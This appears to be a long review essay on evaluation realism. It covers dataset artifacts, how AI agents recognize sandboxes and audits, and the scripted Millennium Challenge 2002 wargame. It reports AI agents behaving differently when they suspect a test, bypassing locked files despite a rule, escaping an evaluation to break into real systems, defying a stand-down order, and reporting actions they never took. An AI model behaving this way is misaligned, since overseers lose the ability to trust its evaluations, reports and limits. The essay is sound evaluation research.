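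Results from SPADE, a detector developed by other people, suggest that the extra traffic mainly removed the artifact rather than making attacks harder to find in general. When SPADE's calculation included the sender's address, it found six attacks in the simulated data and only one or two in the mixed data. In its default setting, which ignores the sender's address, it found eight in the simulated data and between seven and nine in the mixed data.

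Mixing in real traffic only partly solved the problem. All the real traffic went to one server, so mixing could not show whether the addresses of the simulated base's own machines were an artifact. The real traffic also contained at least 33 suspicious web requests, and if a detector had correctly identified one of these as hostile, the scoring would have counted it as a false alarm.

Mixing also brings back the privacy problem that led Lincoln Laboratory to simulate its traffic. Public collections of real traffic leave out the contents of messages, which many detectors need, and complete recordings are difficult to share. The DARPA data therefore remained attractive despite its faults. The 1998 network data became the basis of the 1999 KDD Cup, a machine learning competition with 25 participants, and researchers kept using the competition's data to test new methods. *Analysis of the 1999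 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) reported that the 1999 data was still widely used even though its artifacts were well known. The paper also identified another artifact, an extreme variation in the traffic over time.

### Software that behaves well under analysis

The makers of malicious software often exploit artifacts deliberately, whereas the makers of the DARPA detectors presumably did so unintentionally. Security analysts run suspicious programs in isolated environments to see what they do. Malicious programs have long checked for signs of such an environment, behaved harmlessly when they found them, and attacked only on a victim's machine. Harmless behavior during analysis is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

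*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of AI agents have inherited this problem. It suggests that an agent could plausibly come to behave differently under test if it works over many steps, can use tools to examine its environment, and is under some pressure that makes it useful to appear safe. The paper does not claim that agents are malicious, or even that they have stable goals.

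The last condition can be met without the agent planning anything. Suppose a laboratory trains several versions of a model, runs each in the same sandbox and releases the one that misbehaves least. A version that behaves well only in that sandbox will get the same score as one that behaves well everywhere. Repeated selection could favor a model that has adapted to the sandbox, much as tuning on the DARPA data could favor a detector that had adapted to the simulated base.

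Aonzo and colleagues think the problem may be harder with agents than with malicious software. Malicious software can examine the machine it runs on, but an agent can also consider whether its instructions make sense and whether its actions would have real consequences, and its tools give it more to examine.

The comparison has limits. The author of a malicious program can study analysis tools for months and revise the program until it escapes them, but an agent that remembers nothing between tests has no such opportunity unless its training provides one. Some clues are also weaker than they seem. For example, an agent can infer very little from finding itself in an isolated software container, because many coding agents do real work in such containers.

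Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. This should reveal a model that behaves well only when a particular clue is present, as long as at least one version lacks the clue. But the worst of many results will look bad partly by chance. If a model misbehaves 10% of the time in each of 20 versions, and testers run each one 50 times, the worst version will typically show a rate of about 18%. Testers should therefore rerun the worst version before reporting its rate.

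They also recommend treating an agent's attempts to examine its environment as a warning sign. This is reasonable, but an agent fixing a broken server has to check the clock, the settings and the running programs. Flagging such checks will also produce false alarms, and testers can't measure these in a sandbox that contains only suspicious tasks.

### Background activity for agent sandboxes

The DARPA problem could recur almost exactly in tests of monitors, which are programs that read an agent's transcripts and flag misbehavior. Real examples of sabotage are rare, so a laboratory might have an auditor model write some and take the harmless examples from real work. If the auditor's simulated colleagues are always a little too polite, a monitor could score very well by recognizing the auditor's style. It would then be useless against sabotage in real work, where colleagues don't write that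 way.

The laboratory can reduce this risk by producing harmless and harmful transcripts in the same sandbox, with the same auditor. It should also copy Mahoney and Chan and build a detector that shouldn't work, such as a simple program that uses only the punctuation in colleagues' messages or the last digit of each file size. If this detector distinguishes sabotage from harmless work much better than chance, the data has an artifact, and a more capable monitor may be using it too.

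When the agent itself is under test, the more important artifacts are those that distinguish the sandbox from deployment. A lack of background activity is one such artifact, and it is easy to create. Suppose a test gives an agent access to an employee's mailbox to see whether it will misuse a secret. If the mailbox holds six messages and one contains the secret, the agent will probably read that message and may reasonably conclude that someone put it there for a reason. In a mailbox with 4,000 messages about lunch, invoices and delayed meetings, it might never find the secret. A test with the small mailbox can still show what an agent does once it has found the secret, but it will overstate how often an agent would find and misuse one in an ordinary office.

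Designers can check the background the same way the DARPA traffic was exposed, by counting how quickly new things appear. They could count the new senders, file types and error messages an agent encounters in every hundred tool calls, first in real work and then in the sandbox. If new senders stop appearing in the sandbox after the first hundred calls but keep appearing in real work, the background is too simple. Similar counts would not prove that the background is realistic, because a program can generate new names indefinitely, so designers would still have to read some of the messages to see whether they make sense.

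## How AI agents recognize a sandbox, and what reduces recognition

More convincing tool results and busier mailboxes make an agent's environment more realistic, but they don't fix a task that is suspicious in itself. Researchers therefore need to know whether a model is reacting to the environment or to the task.

### Separating the task from the environment

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* calls the two kinds of recognition task-driven and environment-driven awareness. To separate them, the researchers took ordinary tasks that people had given to a coding agent and reran them in the test environment. If a model could tell these runs from the real ones, the cause had to be the environment, because the tasks were the same.

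The study mainly tested whether four models would sabotage safety research: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. In each scenario, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had to help change or monitor an AI model, sometimes itself. As in Petri, an auditor model played the user and wrote the tool results. The researchers also intercepted requests sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to learn its system prompt and tools, and gave the tested model similar ones.

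They compared three sets of transcripts:

- Real sessions in which UK AISI staff had used Claude Code.
- Re-creations of those sessions. A language model summarized the task in each real session, and the researchers ran the summary in the test environment.
- Sabotage scenarios in the same test environment.

The researchers showed a model one transcript from each of two sets and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation, so guessing would be right half the time. When the choice was between real sessions and re-creations, the pre-release Opus 4.5 was right 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. Every model tested did well at telling sabotage scenarios from real sessions. The models' explanations often mentioned that the sabotage scenarios were unusually sensitive and had high stakes.

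The new environment also improved on standard Petri. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage transcripts from the two, it picked the standard Petri transcript as more like an evaluation 74% of the time.

For these models, the task was a much stronger clue than the environment. The result covers only Anthropic's models, because the comparisons did not include GPT-5. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged re-creations it had produced itself, so Opus 4.1 may have been comparing two models' styles as well as two environments.

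The researchers also searched the scenarios for unprompted remarks about testing by the models. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36% of cases when it reasoned in writing first and 27% when it did not. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 17% and 13%. These counts include passing mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. The models made more of these remarks when the work was safety research than when it was, for example, improving a model's mathematics.

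The study found no sabotage, but the models could recognize the sabotage scenarios when asked, which weakens that evidence. A more realistic environment would not have fixed this, because the tasks themselves made the scenarios recognizable. UK AISI points out that this kind of awareness is less of a problem if the same tasks occur in deployment. A model that suspects a test whenever someone asks it to change another model's values may also suspect one in a real laboratory, in which case the sandbox would predict its behavior reasonably well.

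### What a sandboxed agent can find out

In UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in one of their sandboxes and asked it to find out what it could about how and why it was there. At first, they blocked its access to outside networks, apart from a route to the language models it ran on. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out the full name of the employee operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Many of the clues were ordinary details left in the sandbox, such as names in configuration settings. After each round, the researchers tried to hide the clues the agent had used, but it repeatedly found other ways to get the same information.

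The agent also concluded from what it knew of the Institute's work that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. The evaluator's name is a much stronger clue than an isolated container, because an organization that tests models has few reasons to run one in isolation other than to test it.

The researchers had told the agent to look for evidence of a sandbox, so the experiment measured how much there was to find. An agent fixing a bug would have less reason to inspect its network settings, although it might come across the same names by accident.

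An empty environment can itself suggest a test, so it is probably better to replace the evaluator's details with consistent details about the fictional company that the sandbox represents than to remove them all. A laboratory could also repeat the OpenClaw exercise on each new sandbox before using it, and fix whatever the agent finds.

### Making an audit look more like deployment

Testers need a measure of realism to know whether a remedy works. Ahlqvist and colleagues use the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which a judge model picks a transcript from an audit as more realistic than one from real use. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%, while a rate of 10% means the judge picked the real transcript nine times in ten. In these terms, UK AISI's best result of 62% accuracy would be a win rate of 38%.

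The judge was another copy of the target model, because the researchers wanted to know what the target could recognize. The real transcripts, 20 public chatbot conversations and 20 Claude Code sessions, were mostly mundane, while the audits often involved serious wrongdoing. A low win rate could therefore be due to the task, the environment or both.

An update to Petri introduced a realism filter, one of the simpler remedies. A model scores each message or tool result that the auditor proposes against written instructions about realism, and the auditor must revise it if the score is too low. The filter catches obvious faults, but it judges each message or result separately, and revision stops once the score is high enough.

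Ahlqvist and colleagues developed a more thorough method, called critique refinement. Each time the auditor is about to act, the process runs as follows:

1. The auditor proposes an action, such as a user's message or the output of a command.
2. A copy of the target model reads the transcript so far and the proposed action, and explains how to make them look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the action.
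4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and chooses the one that looks more like deployment. The winner goes into the next round.

In the main version, four proposals each go through two rounds of criticism, and a knockout tournament then picks one to continue the audit. The target AI receives only the winning proposal.

Suppose the auditor, playing a manager, writes, "Delete the safety logs before the inspectors arrive." The critic might object that real managers rarely announce a cover-up. The auditor could then write, "The log folder is nearly full. Can you clear out anything from before June?" This request is more realistic, but it may no longer test whether the model will help destroy evidence, because without any sign of the inspection, the model could reasonably delete the logs.

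Critique refinement did cause audits to drift from their scenarios. Judges scored how well each audit kept to its scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1. Refinement lowered the average only modestly for three of the targets, but for GPT-5.5 the average fell from 0.88 to 0.73. This was mainly because GPT-5.5 was a poor critic. Only about 9% of its critiques mentioned the scenario's specific purpose, compared with 49% of those by Claude Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead, the audits kept to their scenarios better. The gains in realism did not depend on drift, because they also appeared in scenarios where the audits had not drifted.

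Another method changes the software around the target. Coding agents normally run inside a program, often called a scaffold or harness, which supplies the system prompt, tool descriptions and automatic reminders. Standard Petri uses invented versions of all three. DISH, also by Ahlqvist and colleagues, runs the target inside the real program, such as Claude Code, and intercepts the messages between the program and the target. The auditor still plays the user and writes the tool results, so DISH mainly improves physical fidelity, and the simulated computer can still respond wrongly.

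The table shows the realism win rates for critique refinement on about 150 varied scenarios and for DISH on 24 coding scenarios.

| Target model | Standard audit, varied scenarios | Critique refinement | Standard audit, coding scenarios | DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

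Critique refinement roughly tripled the rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and more than tripled it for GPT-5.5, though from a very low base. The models also voiced suspicion of a test about half as often. But every rate in the table is well below 50%, so the targets could still usually pick out the audit. DISH helped less, and its improvement was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the coding scenarios, combining the two methods worked best for every target, but the rate for GPT-5.5 was still only 9%.

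Most of the improvement came from repeated criticism. With Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of criticism raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of several unrevised proposals barely helped. This makes sense because a critic can point out a specific fault for the auditor to fix, whereas a new proposal from the same auditor will often have the same fault.

A win rate above 50% is possible, but it reflects the judge more than the audit. In an experiment with another version of critique refinement, the judge was Haiku 4.5, a less capable model. It gave standard audits a win rate of 66% and refined ones 83%, evidently because it was poor at recognizing what real use looks like.

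Ahlqvist and colleagues also separated task from environment, as UK AISI had. They started each of 50 audits from the first user message of a real Claude Code session, then compared the audit with that session. Even with whichever method worked better, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 recognized the re-creation more than 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the best of the older models in the UK AISI study. The sessions and environments were different, so better models may not explain the whole gap. Still, UK AISI's encouraging result about environments apparently doesn't carry over to newer models and other simulations.

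### Starting from a real session

An auditor has less to invent if the test begins with real work. One method, LURE, replays a recorded agent session and adds one test request at the end. OpenAI researchers have new models respond partway through real conversations, mainly to forecast how they will behave after release.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* uses public recordings of programmers working with Claude Code. A language model reads each recording and picks a natural stopping point. From there, an auditor plays both the user and the computer for up to three exchanges with the target model, and steers toward a situation where the target might exceed its instructions. For example, the target may find that a file it needs to edit is locked. A judge reads the recorded part for context but scores only what happens afterwards.

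The researchers ran 900 of these audits on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In a sample of 90, the realism win rate was 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions the audits started from. When the auditor built audits of the same situations from scratch, the rate was 29%. A search of the 900 audits found five in which the target wondered whether something was a test or artificial, and none in which it stated outright that it was. The same search flagged one of 100 real sessions.

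These rates are much better than those of Ahlqvist and colleagues, but the two sets aren't comparable. Here the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash for every target, rather than the target itself, and a more capable model might have noticed more. The judge also read the real beginning of each session along with the simulated end, so a long and convincing beginning could make up for a weak end. The 90 audits came from only 10 sessions.

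Another clue, which the study did not look for, is that the targets had not written the earlier messages presented as their own. All the recorded work was Claude's, and none of the targets was a Claude model. A target might notice the mismatch and behave differently, whether or not it suspected a test. Testers can avoid this by using the target's own sessions, but a new model does not have any yet.

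The models still misbehaved when the audits were more realistic. When a file was locked, all three models bypassed the lock or found another way to change the protected content in 87% to 94% of audits. They may have been honestly trying to repair a broken permission, so the researchers repeated the test with a written project rule against editing locked files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still got around the lock in 13 of 100 audits. In other scenarios, the auditor was so restrained that the agents sometimes had no opportunity to misbehave. For example, some agents never ran a command that would have revealed a colleague's credentials, so their good behavior is not evidence that they would have chosen not to misuse them.

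### Whether recognition hides misbehavior or encourages it

People usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test, and there is some direct evidence of this. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes research by Schoen and colleagues, who found that reasoning about a possible test can reduce covert actions, and that removing such reasoning can increase them. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of runs where the model happened to suspect a test with runs where it didn't, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. But changing a model's reasoning could also affect its behavior in other ways. Anthropic has also reported that its Claude models misbehave more when researchers reduce their awareness of a test.

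Recognition can have the opposite effect if the model thinks the test rewards success by any means. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduces the circumstances of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one run, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its capabilities, so it tried inventive methods that were out of bounds. More often, agents inferred that they were being tested on whether they would make up results when a task was impossible.

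It matters which test a model thinks it is taking, because it may be unusually careful if it suspects a test of honesty and unusually reckless if it suspects a test of hacking skill. During the actual incident, OpenAI's agents correctly recognized a well-known public evaluation, but the systems they attacked were real.

In the more realistic audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, scores for troubling behavior rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and, slightly, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. The researchers found that the method had not simply produced different audits for different targets. For the three targets they examined in detail (all but Gemini), the audits became longer, more gradual and less openly harmful, but the models responded differently.

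In one scenario, the target acted as a shopping assistant for an illegal drug marketplace. In the standard audit, the system prompt described the marketplace openly and the user asked for a drug by name. Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined audit, the system prompt read like one for ordinary online shop software, and the user wrote like a customer worried about unreliable sellers. Sonnet 4.6 ran a search and returned a ranked list of sellers, then stopped a turn later and wrote that it should have refused at the start. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused in both audits.

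This could mean that Sonnet 4.6 refused the first version because it looked like a test, or equally that a blunt request for illegal drugs is easier to recognize as wrong. The two audits don't show which explanation is right, because they differed in both apparent realism and the content of the request.

Opus 4.8, by contrast, sometimes reported actions it hadn't taken, including sending an email when it had no email tool. The standard audits were too short and had too few tools for this to happen, so the increase probably had little to do with whether Opus 4.8 suspected a test.

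GPT-5.5's scores fell largely because the realistic audits removed the extreme circumstances it had reacted to. In one standard audit, it was monitoring a power station's emissions and found that managers were hiding violations from the regulator. It alerted the regulator. A director then told it to stand down, but it sent a second alert when it learned that a false report was about to go out. In the realistic version, GPT-5.5 sent one authorized alert and left the remaining decisions to management. But emissions in that version stayed within the legal limit and the plant manager was available, so it did not test what GPT-5.5 would do in the original emergency.

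Results for Google's Gemini agents were similar to those for GPT-5.5. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar found that measured sabotage fell almost to zero when they made environments more realistic and nudged the models less. Because they changed both, some of the earlier sabotage may have been a response to the nudges.

A cleaner experiment would keep the request, the stakes and the tools the same and change only a clue that the agent is being tested, such as whether a folder is named "evaluation scenarios" or something neutral. The direction of any effect might still vary between models, so testers would have to repeat the experiment for each one.

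### What the measurements miss

Searches for stated suspicion miss a model that recognizes a test but writes nothing about it. In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers later asked it what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so 45% probably overstates how often the model recognized the test while working, but 2% could easily be far too low.

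Critique refinement can also stop a model from mentioning tests that it can still recognize. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for spoken awareness of being tested fell from 0.19 to below 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, meaning it could still identify the audit about nine times out of ten when a researcher asked it to compare transcripts.

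Researchers also can't always read a model's reasoning. UK AISI found no cases of GPT-5 saying it was being tested, but it had no access to that model's reasoning. Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, the robot benchmark *SayDo* found suspicion of a test in 19% of those that consisted of a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model controlled a robot step by step. Most of the suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to support any conclusion about them.

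The rate at which a model says it is being tested is easier to interpret alongside the same rate in real use, which isn't necessarily zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, a newly developed model, mentioned tests about as often in its developers' safety evaluations as in deployment, except in evaluations where users tried to trick it into breaking its rules. The developers expected that exception because Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting such a trick, and doing so may help it resist.

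Some researchers discard any run in which the model voices suspicion. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, a study of agents that leave harmful instructions for later agents. They had language models check every environment for signs of a test, then dropped the runs in which an agent still mentioned one. They describe this as "conservative rather than foolproof", since an agent may recognize a test without saying so.

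Discarding runs in which the agent voices suspicion can also make the result hard to interpret. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20 of 100 runs. It voices suspicion in 40 runs and misbehaves in two of those, so discarding the 40 raises the rate from 20% to 30% (18 of 60). The higher rate is a better estimate for deployment if suspicion restrained the agent. But if the agent was suspicious mainly in the most blatant scenarios, which it would have refused anyway, discarding those runs only removes the easy cases. Researchers should report both rates.

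The judges make mistakes too. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a person rate the spoken awareness in 65 transcripts and compared the ratings with those of several models. The average ratings of the two best judges had a correlation of 0.80 with the person's, but those of an older judge, GPT-5.4, had a correlation of at most 0.25. At least one judge had already flagged each of the 65 transcripts, so the comparison could not reveal signs that every judge had missed. The researchers did not check the realism win rate against human judgment, and they found cases in which it was inconsistent, as when a judge prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A.

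Because the target is both critic and judge, the method might make audits match the target's idea of deployment, including its mistakes, much as a manufacturer could tune a flight simulator to the regulator's test points. The researchers also found improvements in early experiments with other judges, so the gains probably do not just reflect the target's preferences. A target could also, in principle, use its criticism to help another copy of itself recognize or pass the audit. The researchers saw no sign of this, though they did not study it in depth.

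Realism also takes computing power. Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount to run long, many-branched audits, which found more troubling behavior than the realistic audits did. For Sonnet 4.6, however, much of this advantage came from branches that had drifted away from the scenario. When the researchers excluded these, the worst remaining branch scored 0.36 for troubling behavior, compared with 0.35 for the realistic audit and 0.23 for a standard audit.

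Recognition may be harder to reduce in the newest models. In 89% of its runs in an investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The rate was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. The researchers left Astra out of another part of the investigation, a simulated replay of a real security incident, because it recognized the simulation too often for them to be confident in its results.

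## Scripts, restricted opponents and umpires

Even an agent that believes its sandbox is a real workplace can respond only to what the designers put there. The designers decide what goes wrong, which ways out are available and what each action achieves. The staff of a military exercise make the same decisions, and a large American exercise in 2002 shows how those decisions can determine the result in advance. Its records are unusually detailed because the officer who played the enemy wrote down the restrictions on his forces before the exercise ended.

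### What Millennium Challenge was meant to test

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran Millennium Challenge 2002 in July and August of that year. Congress had required the exercise. According to the command's final report, more than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations. Some moved real troops, ships and aircraft, while others fought only in a computer simulation. Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, reports that the exercise cost $250 million and linked 42 models and simulations.

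The scenario was set in the Gulf in 2007. A US force, called Blue, faced a general whose country had lost control of him. Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge* that Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. The opposing force, called Red, had 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general.

The command wanted to test rapid decisive operations, a concept for defeating an enemy quickly by attacking its will and ability to resist instead of wearing down its forces. It drew on operational net assessment, a detailed analysis of the enemy's military, politics and economy, and effects-based operations, which combined weapons with diplomacy, information and economic pressure. According to Myers, an analyst at the command, the hypothesis was that a headquarters with these tools could conduct rapid decisive operations against "a determined 2007 enemy".

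A test of this hypothesis needed an enemy free to try to win. General Kernan, the head of the command, promised one beforehand, saying that the opposing force had "the ability to win here". The planning documents were less clear. Van Riper (2002) reviewed them in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* and found that the stated aims included demonstrating, assessing and exploring the concept. A script is acceptable in a demonstration, but it makes an assessment worth little if it leaves the concept no chance of failing.

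### The attack on the fleet

Blue gave Red until July 27 to meet a list of demands. Van Riper, playing the rogue general, saw warships gathering in the Gulf and knew that the United States had announced a policy of striking first. He concluded that war was coming and attacked before Blue could. Red fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent speedboats full of explosives toward the fleet. By Zenko's count, Blue lost 19 ships, including its aircraft carrier, and Van Riper said it was over in five or ten minutes.

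Red had avoided the kinds of communication that Blue was good at intercepting. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and airfield towers signaled to pilots with lights. On July 26, Red rehearsed the attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and saw no reaction from Blue. A military assessment dated July 15 had already noted that Red's flights looked like practice for hitting a major US ship with many weapons at once. Van Riper cited it when he asked why operational net assessment had failed to detect that Red was developing the ability to coordinate an attack.

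The size of the loss is less informative, because the simulation had put the fleet at a disadvantage. Kernan explained in a press briefing (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002) that the real ships had to stay in particular lanes near the coast. The simulation placed its ships where the real ones were, so the fleet sat within sight of the shore, when the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. Staff had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defenses because they had kept firing at commercial ships and aircraft.

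Van Riper's report describes another fault in Red's favor, which prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience recalculated the losses without any hits from air-launched missiles, and found that only one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived. This was a sensible check, but it didn't correct for the fleet's position or the other missing defenses. The 19 losses are therefore a poor forecast of a real battle, but reasonable evidence that Red could surprise Blue.

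### How exercise control restricted Red

Real troops were waiting in North Carolina and California to carry out a landing, so Kernan told exercise control to refloat the virtual ships. In the official result, only a handful of ships had sunk, and none of them was a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, control had worked backward from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". (JTF stands for joint task force.)

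The table lists this and five other restrictions from his report. The last column gives the question each one made impossible to answer.

| What exercise control did | Reason given | Question it left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Barred Red from starting any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff to support the simulation around the clock | Could Blue cope with attacks at any hour? |
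| Refused Red's requests to shoot down an airliner carrying Blue's forces and a tanker aircraft | For the airliner, the computer run for Blue's deployment could not be stopped or changed | Could Blue deploy on time if it lost aircraft? |
| Restored most of the lost ships | Blue needed them to continue | Would the fleet survive long enough to support a landing? |
| Refused to let Red use nerve gas | It was out of character for Red's general; later, Blue's response would have been too highly classified | Could Blue invade under chemical attack? |
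| Told Red's air defenses to turn on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes | The simulation had to match the live landing | Would transport aircraft reach their targets? |
| Had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Could Blue capture the islands? |

Control also changed the night rules on July 28 and again on July 29. In the final version, Red could not start a fight on land at night, but Blue could.

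From July 29, the exercise director sent instructions to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to Van Riper, who soon stopped commanding Red and became an adviser. His report says that Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy after that date, and that control often chose the result it wanted first and then scripted events to produce it.

In two cases, exercise control produced results that the new concepts were supposed to produce. Control gave Bell's staff the information for a planned raid on a terrorist group, and no one connected it to the operational net assessment database until later. Bell presented the raid as evidence that the assessment was useful. Blue also failed to find Red's commander in the simulation. From August 5, control scripted his location every day until Blue killed him, as planned, on August 9.

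Van Riper was not a neutral witness, since Zenko says he already considered the concepts dangerous and wanted to expose their weaknesses. But Van Riper's report includes the text of several messages from control, and it rates some restrictions as having little effect on the assessment. The command's final report also supports his main point. According to a passage Zenko quotes from it, Red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory.

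Few people outside the military could check any of this at the time. According to the National Security Archive (2024), one of its researchers requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it.

### The command's defense

Kernan argued that Van Riper had misunderstood the event by treating it as an exercise, when it was primarily an experiment. The command had about 17 days for the whole program and had the transport planes for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated a landing area with chemicals in a real war, Blue would have waited or landed somewhere else. In the experiment, it could do neither, because the planes would have left and troops could land only in the available training areas. Kernan denied that the command had decided the outcome in advance, but regretted using the phrase "free play".

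Part of this defense is convincing. Kernan said that one forced raid was meant to test how quickly a commander could gather information, plan and issue orders, and that winning mattered less. A scripted emergency can test this. The experiment also tested equipment that let the commander work while flying across the country. He stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, apart from a break of about 15 minutes. That is useful evidence about the equipment even if Red's surrender on the islands was scripted.

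The defense doesn't work for the larger hypothesis, which was about defeating a determined enemy. Myers wrote that most participants considered the experiment a success in determining whether US forces could conduct rapid decisive operations within the decade. Some of them may have been right about the forces, but they could not have learned it from a victory that the exercise controllers arranged.

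Kernan said that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations and operational net assessment both needed more work. But Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the command's deputy commander claimed the exercise had validated its three main concepts, including effects-based operations. Anderson had been on the red team, so he was a party to the dispute.

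### When it is reasonable to start again

Refloating the ships was reasonable as training. Sending thousands of troops home because a simulated fleet had sunk would have wasted their time and a lot of money. Bell's staff also learned from the defeat and fended off Red's later attacks. Flight instructors similarly reset a simulator after a crash and let the student try again.

A restart is misleading when the analysis omits what happened before it. Anderson and Dilegge say that control restored the fleet several times, and Red lost some of its capabilities each time until Blue could compete. Control had promised Red that the analysis would mention the earlier results, but the analysis omitted them.

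With better records, this could have been a useful experiment. Suppose Blue loses to the full Red force, loses again when Red has no speedboats, and wins when Red also has no missiles on merchant ships. These results would suggest that the missiles on merchant ships were the main problem. If the command reported only the third result, Blue would appear able to defeat Red. Even all three results would be weak evidence, because Blue was also learning between attempts. The command would need to repeat each version with fresh players.

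Restarts can bias agent tests in the opposite direction. Control restarted the exercise until the side it favored could win, whereas an auditor model that can rewind a conversation may keep trying until the target model fails. If a target has a 5% chance of misbehaving in each of 20 independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of misbehaving at least once. Rewinding is a good way to find an example of misbehavior, but reporting only the worst attempt will greatly exaggerate how often it happens. Ahlqvist and colleagues turned off rewinding in their main experiments, so each audit produced a single conversation. Testers who allow rewinding should report the number of attempts and the result of the first one.

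### Who decides what an action achieved

A dispute about how many ships sank is a dispute about adjudication. Umpires have worked in several ways since the 1820s, when players of the Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel settled combat with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires had switched to using their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, takes three definitions from a US Naval War College handbook:

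- In rigid adjudication, fixed rules, data and procedures determine the result. This limits the umpire's bias, but the rules may not cover an unusual move.
- In free adjudication, umpires decide from their professional judgement and experience.
- In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result, and the lead umpire can modify or overrule it.

Epstein also summarizes an argument by Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on whether wargames produce valid results. Downes-Martin thinks umpires are the dominant players rather than impartial controllers, because they control the reality that everyone else sees. He therefore recommends analyzing umpires' decisions the same way as other players' decisions.

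Zenko reports that in a 2001 exercise, the year before Millennium Challenge, the umpires told Van Riper that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The umpires had assumed that future sensors would find them. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its concepts. An analysis of only the two commanders' decisions would have missed the umpires' assumption about the sensors, which mattered most.

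Semi-rigid rules don't necessarily prevent this. The handling of the ship losses in 2002 was semi-rigid, since the simulation produced a result and control overruled it. The rules would have limited control's influence only if control had also faced limits on how far it could depart from them, or had been required to publish its reasons.

### When AI judges rule twice

Most open-ended agent tests now have AI umpires. Epstein tested how much an AI judge's rulings depend on the adjudication method, using a policy exercise about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Players took the roles of the laboratory, investigators, regulators and others. Their moves came from a fixed script, so they couldn't react to the judge. Nine games with 42 actions each gave 378 actions to judge.

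For each action, the player claims a probability of success and lists arguments for and against. An umpire turns these into a target number and a modifier, which is added to the roll of a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the original rolls and changed only the umpire.

In one example, a player claims a 60% chance of success and rolls a 10 on a 20-sided die. The fixed rules turn 60% into a target of 9, because 12 of the 20 numbers are 9 or higher. They also add 2 to the roll, making it 12, so the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, sets a target of 12 and adds nothing to the roll, so the action fails. The player's chance of success was 70% under the fixed rules and 45% under Gemini's ruling.

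Under semi-rigid adjudication, the judge started with the target given by the rules and could adjust both it and the modifier, giving reasons. Under free adjudication, the judge set the target itself. Epstein then reran each judge on the same actions. The table shows how often an action's outcome changed between success and failure.

| Judge | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
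|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

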